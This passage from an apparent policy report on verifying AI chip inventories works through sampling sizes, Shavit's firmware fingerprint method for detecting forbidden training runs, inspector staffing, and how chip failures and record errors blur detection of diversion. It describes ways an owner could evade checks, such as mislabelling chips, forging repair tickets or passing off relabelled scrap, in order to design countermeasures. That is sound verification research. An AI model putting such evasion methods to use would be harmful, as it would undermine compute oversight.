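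Suppose an owner has 50,000 A100s, 30,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s. Measured by 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 counts as 2.28 H100e and an A100 as 0.32, so the average chip in this stock counts as 0.91. With that average and M = 400, the formula gives D = 439 and a sample of 524. But the diverter can reach M by taking 176 B200s, and a sample of 524 chips from the whole list has only a 60% chance of including at least one of those. The verifier would need to check 1,300 chips to raise that chance to 90%.

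There is a cheaper solution, which is to sample each model separately as though all of M might be missing from it:

| Model on the list | Chips | H100e per chip | Removals that reach M = 400 | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 50,000 | 0.32 | 1,268 | 91 |
| H100 | 30,000 | 1 | 400 | 173 |
| B200 | 20,000 | 2.28 | 176 | 260 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | 524 |

The total is still 524, but half of the checks now go to the B200s, which make up a fifth of the chips and half of the computing capacity. The IAEA (1982) reached nearly the same allocation through game theory. In its model, the diverter chooses which items to falsify, and the inspector minimizes the diverter's best chance of escaping detection. The inspector's best strategy is to allocate checks in proportion to the total material in each group. Once M and β are fixed, the allocation stays the same even if some groups cost more to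 check than others.

Weighted selection achieves the same result without separate groups. The verifier draws chips from the whole list, with each chip's chance of selection proportional to its H100e. Every diverted H100e is then equally likely to be found, whichever model it came from. The chance that n draws all miss is

(1 − M/total H100e)^n,

and with a total of about 91,300 H100e, the verifier needs 525 draws.

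Sorting by model works better for AI chips than for the nuclear items in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, whose contents vary even within a stratum. It also concentrates the work on recent purchases because, according to Epoch AI, chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of the world's computing capacity even if chips never wore out.

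However, the verifier sorts the chips by what the owner has declared. If the owner lists B200s as A100s, each one hides 1.96 H100e in the group that gets the fewest checks. The owner can hide 400 H100e with only 205 of them, and the 91 checks on the A100s have a 31% chance of including at least one. To guard against this, the verifier would need 559 checks in that group, using a test that can recognize a strong chip running slowly.

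### Shavit's equation

The first detailed calculation of this kind for AI chips concerned their use rather than their presence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip's firmware should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check those chips for tampering. The owner would have to explain each fingerprint with a record of the training run that produced it.

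With N for the number of chips and β for the accepted risk of missing a forbidden run, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = [ln β / ln(1 − w × H/(aTN))] × T_m/T.

H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is what one chip computes in a day, T is the length of the run in days and T_m is the length of the monitoring period. The equation has three parts:

1. The run needs H/(aT) chips, which is D in the inventory formula. A randomly chosen chip is one of them with probability H/(aTN).
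2. A chip used in the run has recorded at least one fingerprint with probability w = 1 − e^(−f × T_m), where f is the average number of recordings per day. With one recording every ten days and a 30-day period, w is 95%. It acts as an identification probability, because a chip with no fingerprint reveals nothing.
3. A run that lasts several monitoring periods gives inspectors several chances to catch it, so they can divide the sample among the periods. This is the factor T_m/T.

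Shavit used the equation to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90% chance of catching a run. The figures assume chips as fast as an H100 running at full speed:

| Training run | Size (FLOP) | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
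| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

GPT-3 and PaLM are language models that OpenAI and Google trained in the early 2020s. The last three rows are projections for larger models, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla.

The length of the run has little effect on the chance of detection. An evader who takes twice as long needs half as many chips, but inspectors then have twice as many chances to find one. Shavit calculated that even a run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the evader either, because the same number of fingerprints is spread over more chips.

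The number of samples per year therefore depends mainly on how many runs of size H the whole stock could complete:

samples per year ≈ 365 × (2.3/w) × N × a/H.

The Chinchilla-1T row is the closest to California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. With that total and California's threshold, the number of samples needed each year rises from 6,020 to about 15,300. With 50 million H100e, roughly the total at the end of 2026 if growth continued at the same rate, it is about 38,200.

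These figures are cautious because they assume that chips run at full speed, so a run needs fewer chips than it would in practice. At 40% utilization, the 38,200 falls to about 15,300. The inventory formula gives almost the same answer. For M = 4,000 and a stock of 50 million, it requires about 28,800 checks, or 14,400 a year over a two-year run.

An inventory check finds a chip that is missing or is not the declared model, while Shavit's inspection can find a listed chip that stayed in its slot and did forbidden work. Shavit's inspection needs much more preparation, because manufacturers would have to add the recording firmware and owners would have to keep training records. Fingerprints from the first H FLOP of a run also don't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, although a verifier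 could set the threshold lower to compensate. Chips used for other scientific computing might also need an exemption, which would leave them outside the guarantee.

### From samples to inspectors

Baker used a slight variant of Shavit's equation to assess whether this much inspection would be feasible under a treaty. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that they could be hidden among 2.5 billion, a number deliberately set far above the stock that existed in 2023. To have a 90% chance of detecting such a violation, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year.

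For comparison, Baker roughly estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, assuming that they take inventory at 80% of some 700 facilities and examine an average of 250 items at each. The range for chips is therefore 0.4 to 4 times that number.

Today's stock is much smaller than Baker's, but the amounts that matter may be smaller too. With 50 million H100e and an M of 400, a verifier needs about 287,000 checks, which is near the middle of Baker's range. With an M of 4,000, the number is well below it.

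Shavit suggests that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought the chips to a central place. At that rate, one full sample a year from a stock of 50 million H100s would require these numbers of inspectors:

| M (H100e) | Checks a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,700,000 | 6,702 |
| 400 | 287,000 | 287 |
| 4,000 | 28,800 | 29 |
| 40,000 | 2,900 | 3 |

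The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By comparison, Shavit estimated that checking for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors, assuming a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or the equivalent of 30 million H100s. If growth continued at the past year's rate, the world's stock passed that total in the first half of 2026.

The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess, and it may be too high for fieldwork because it requires checking four or five chips every working day, including travel days. Baker's count of 140,000 items, divided among 280 inspectors, comes to 500 each. An inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

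Other assumptions could also raise the totals. For an M of 4,000, a verifier who wanted a 90% chance of detection every quarter would need 116 inspectors instead of 29. If each inspector also managed only 500 checks a year and the checks missed half of the falsified chips, the number would rise to 461. Physical inspection for an M of 4,000 is therefore feasible under favourable assumptions, but would otherwise be a major undertaking. For an M of 16, it is infeasible even under the favourable assumptions.

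Remote attestation can reduce this work, but only as far as the verifier trusts it. Software could challenge every powered-on chip on the list at little cost. But if the owner might have extracted the keys from 400 chips in a stock of 100,000, only physical examination would find those chips, and inspectors would still have to examine 574. They could examine fewer if extracting 400 keys were so expensive or slow that few owners would attempt it.

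Inspections also interrupt owners' work. Baker assumed, pessimistically, that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. An owner of 100,000 H100s would then lose about 0.16% of the available computing time to 574 checks a year. If M were 16, the loss would rise to 3.7%, equivalent to shutting down the whole stock for 13 days a year.

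## Telling falsification from broken chips and record errors

The sample sizes so far assume that every wrong entry on the list is a falsified one. In a working data centre, chips break, technicians swap them, and sometimes nobody updates the list. The IAEA treats a significant difference between an operator's figure and an inspector's as a sign of possible diversion that needs further investigation. A chip verifier would have to do the same, because an honest owner's list can be wrong for several reasons:

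- A chip has failed and is on a repair bench or on its way to the manufacturer.
- A technician has replaced a chip, but the list still shows the old serial number.
- A chip is in transit between two of the owner's sites.
- Someone has mistyped a serial number or put two chips back in each other's slots.
- A chip is in its slot but runs below its declared speed because it is overheating or worn.

An unrecorded replacement is especially hard to distinguish from falsification. An inspector would find the listed chip gone and an unlisted one in its slot, just as if the owner had diverted the original and put in a substitute.

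A server's count can also omit chips that are still installed. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines at Google. When several GPUs in a machine were reported missing, 76.3% of the repairs it recommended were to the links that connect GPUs to the rest of the machine, and only 8.5% were to the GPUs themselves. A single missing GPU, however, usually means a faulty GPU. An inspector who relied on the server's count would often record chips as missing when they were in their slots.

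### How often chips fail

The best figure for how often chips are physically replaced comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. The four A100s would no longer start up, and the two H100s had irreparable memory errors. Six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years is 0.45% a year, the rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

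With only six failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.97% a year, assuming chips fail independently. The H100s' rate was 0.8%, more than twice the A100s', but it is based on only two failures in the first months of operation.

Faults that interrupt work are far more common than faults that require replacing a chip. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a training job of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At Delta's rate, technicians would replace about one chip a day in the same stock. Many interruptions come from software, cables or other parts, and a GPU that causes one can often stay in use. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which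 restarting the training processes resolved 73%. Frequent interruptions would therefore do little to explain hundreds of missing chips.

Repairs can still make chips temporarily unavailable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that servers were out of service 0.6–0.7% of the time, and one server took 23 hours to return to service after a single GPU error. If the same share of a stock of 100,000 chips were out of service, 600 to 700 chips would fail to respond to an electronic challenge at any given moment.

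### Errors in the records

Good figures on the accuracy of data-centre asset records are hard to find. Wen and colleagues mention that Google's repair histories contain occasional mis-recorded actions, but they don't say how many.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a case in a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, where technicians replaced hardware but nobody renewed the software licences for the GPUs. The servers could not rejoin the pool of available machines, and attempts to restart a training job failed for hours. A declaration generated from that pool would have left out chips that were on site and ready to work.

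The same operators kept slow servers out of large training jobs by running small jobs on them instead, and set one server aside this way for 793 hours. A verifier who had been told that the whole cluster was training one model would have found that server's eight chips doing something else, which would look the same as hidden work.

When replacements are recorded late, the number of wrong entries at any time is the number of replacements per day multiplied by the delay in days. At Delta's rate, an owner of 100,000 chips makes about 450 replacements a year. If technicians take two weeks to record each one, about 17 entries are wrong on an average day, slightly more than the 16 missing chips that a verifier would have to find under the strictest threshold.

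### What innocent errors do to a sample

Suppose that 0.2% of entries, or 200 in a stock of 100,000, are innocently wrong. This rate is probably not pessimistic. Late recording of replacements would cause that many errors by itself only if the delay averaged more than five months, but repairs, transfers and typing mistakes also cause errors.

The sample of 574 chips, designed to find 400 missing ones, will then include 1.1 innocent errors on average. If the verifier treats any discrepancy as a violation, an honest owner fails the inspection 68% of the time. The sample of 13,404, designed to find 16 missing chips, will include about 27 innocent errors, so an honest owner practically always fails.

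The owner's list would need fewer than two wrong entries in 100,000 to bring the false alarm probability for the smaller sample down to 1% under a rule that allows no errors.

The alternative is to tolerate a few discrepancies and check more chips. If the verifier checks 3,000 chips, an honest owner will have about 6 wrong entries among them, and an owner who has also diverted 400 chips will have about 18. An alarm set at 13 goes off for fewer than 1% of honest owners and about 91% of such diverters. But 3,000 checks is more than five times the original sample. The next table applies the same reasoning to other amounts, with a 90% chance of detection and a false alarm probability of at most 1%:

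| Chips diverted from 100,000 | Checks if the list has no innocent errors | Chance that an honest owner with 200 errors fails that check | Checks if the verifier tolerates some errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 58 | 11% | 127 (alarm at 3) |
| 400 | 574 | 68% | 3,000 (alarm at 13) |
| 16 | 13,404 | Almost 100% | Not achievable |

Even if the verifier checks the whole stock, counting discrepancies cannot reliably reveal the diversion of 16 chips. Sixteen chips are 0.016% of the stock, less than a tenth of the assumed error rate. If innocent errors occur independently, the number per honest owner has a standard deviation of about 14. An alarm set so that only 1% of honest owners trigger it would catch an owner who diverted 16 chips about 11% of the time. The verifier therefore has to find out what happened to each chip.

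Measurements also cause false alarms. The usual 1% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so if inspectors tested 574 correct chips, about five or six would fail. Retesting those few takes little work, and if the errors in the two tests are independent, a correct chip would fail both only once in 10,000 cases.

A chip with a real fault will fail again if retested. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) examines maintenance tickets for more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance and includes high temperature among the common faults it tries to predict. Inspectors can test for overheating by moving a slow chip to a server with good cooling. An overheated H100 should recover there, while an H20 passed off as an H100 will stay slow.

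Wrong answers from a chip take longer to diagnose. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. A genuine chip with such a fault could run a verifier's arithmetic test at the right speed but fail it by returning wrong results.

### Reporting changes before the draw

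The easiest remedy is to have owners report each replacement, repair and transfer within a day or so. The owner with 100,000 chips would file about one replacement report a day. With a one-day delay, replacements would leave one or two entries wrong at a time, instead of 17.

Most of the information already exists. ByteDance's tickets record the affected GPU, the type of fault, when it occurred and sometimes when the repair was finished. The remaining work is mainly to connect repair systems to the inventory and to make technicians scan serial numbers every time they move a chip, including when they take one out and put it back.

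The owner should have to submit these reports before learning which chips the verifier has picked. A repair ticket filed a week before the draw is decent evidence that the chip was broken then, but one filed an hour after the draw may just be an excuse. The verifier can enforce this order by freezing the list of reports, or receiving a cryptographic hash of it, before drawing the sample.

Corrections to the list need checking too. In plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, an operator can hide a diversion by reporting false losses, transfers to waste or corrections to earlier declarations. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" because they let the operator adjust the "material unaccounted for" to a convenient figure. It also checks whether they follow an unexpected trend over time. A chip owner could similarly hide a diversion by repeatedly reporting repairs that never happened.

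### Broken chips as a cover for diversion

If the verifier accepts any loss rate without evidence, owners can divert chips up to that rate and report them as losses. At 0.45% a year, an owner of 100,000 chips could divert 450 a year, more than an M of 400. Across a worldwide stock of 50 million H100s, owners could divert 225,000 chips a year, or 56 times an M of 4,000.

The verifier cannot yet rely on spotting owners who report too many failures, because nobody knows the normal rate well enough. Delta's six replacements give a plausible range of about 160 to 970 failures a year in a stock of 100,000 chips, and the rate will also vary with the chip's design, age and cooling. An owner with 300 real failures could report 700 and still be within that range.

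The better reply is to require the owner to produce the broken chips. A failed H100 still exists and has a serial number, while a diverted one is somewhere else. If 16 of 450 reported failures were false, inspectors would need to ask for only 61 of the 450 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing 16, because the pool is so small. They could also check all 450, which would take one inspector about half a year at Shavit's suggested rate of 1,000 chips a year. For the worldwide stock, a sample of about 1,300 of the 225,000 reported failures would give the same chance of picking at least one of 400 false ones.

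Keeping failed units takes storage space and, more importantly, time. If the owner has to hold each one for 90 days, about 110 will be in storage at once. Manufacturers often want a faulty part back before they replace it under warranty, so the rule could let owners return it as long as the manufacturer keeps it for inspection. An owner who wants to destroy a chip could do so in front of an inspector.

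Broken chips are also harder to identify than working ones. Delta's four failed A100s would not start up, so they probably could not have signed a challenge. A diverter could buy scrap H100s, copy the missing chips' serial numbers onto them and hand them over instead. Inspectors would need to examine each broken chip as they would a suspected replica, and ask the manufacturer whether it had already taken back a chip with that serial number. Records of past attestations would help, since the chip's last valid signature should date from shortly before the reported fault.

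### Follow-up samples

A single unexplained discrepancy is weak evidence of falsification. With 200 innocent errors in the stock, an inspector who checks 574 chips has a 36% chance of finding exactly one wrong entry if the owner is honest, and an 11% chance if the owner has also diverted 400 chips. Finding exactly one wrong entry is therefore more than three times as likely if the owner is honest, but finding four is about eight times as likely if the owner has diverted the chips.

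When the first sample is unclear, the verifier can draw a second one instead of checking 3,000 chips at every inspection. The easiest chips to check first are the others in the same server, because a typing mistake usually affects one chip, while a smuggler who takes a complete server removes eight. Inspectors should also draw from the whole stock, because a smuggler may have spread the gaps so that each looks like an isolated mistake.

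Confirming the causes of innocent errors further reduces the number of checks needed. If the verifier can do this for 19 of every 20 innocent errors, only about 10 in the whole stock remain unexplained. The verifier can then detect a diversion of 400 chips with about 950 checks, raising an alarm if it finds two unexplained chips. To detect a diversion of 16, it would need to confirm an explanation for practically every innocent error.

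This works only if diverters can't obtain explanations as easily as honest owners can. If forged tickets and relabelled scrap covered half of the diverted chips, the identification probability would fall to 0.5 and the verifier would need roughly twice as many checks.

### Agreed steps of escalation

The two sides should settle in advance what happens after a discrepancy. Without such rules, a verifier might make an accusation over a typing mistake, or an owner might spend months blaming broken hardware. Avellar and Grunewald propose inspection reports that list each discrepancy with the owner's explanation or proposed correction, and any recommendation for further review or enforcement. A fuller procedure for chips might run as follows:

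1. During the visit, inspectors search the rest of the server, the spare-parts store and the repair area, and retest any chip that failed a measurement.
2. Within 48 hours, the owner produces the missing chip or shows where it is with a record from an outsider, such as a courier or the manufacturer.
3. If the chip is still missing, inspectors seal the affected racks and draw a follow-up sample.
4. If the follow-up finds more unexplained gaps, or the chip has not turned up after 30 days, the verifier reports the case to the licensing authority or the treaty's governing body.

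The first two steps should settle most innocent cases within days. The third is expensive because sealed racks may earn nothing, so owners would have a reason to keep their lists accurate.

The 48-hour limit has to allow for honest owners whose chips are with a courier, so it also gives some diverters time to bring a chip back. When a chip reappears, inspectors should therefore ask where it has been, not just tick it off the list.

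Chips that never turn up should go into a running total for each owner. An owner who loses eight chips every quarter might never trigger an alarm at any single inspection, but would lose 32 in a year, twice the number that the strictest proposal would let anyone keep unmonitored.
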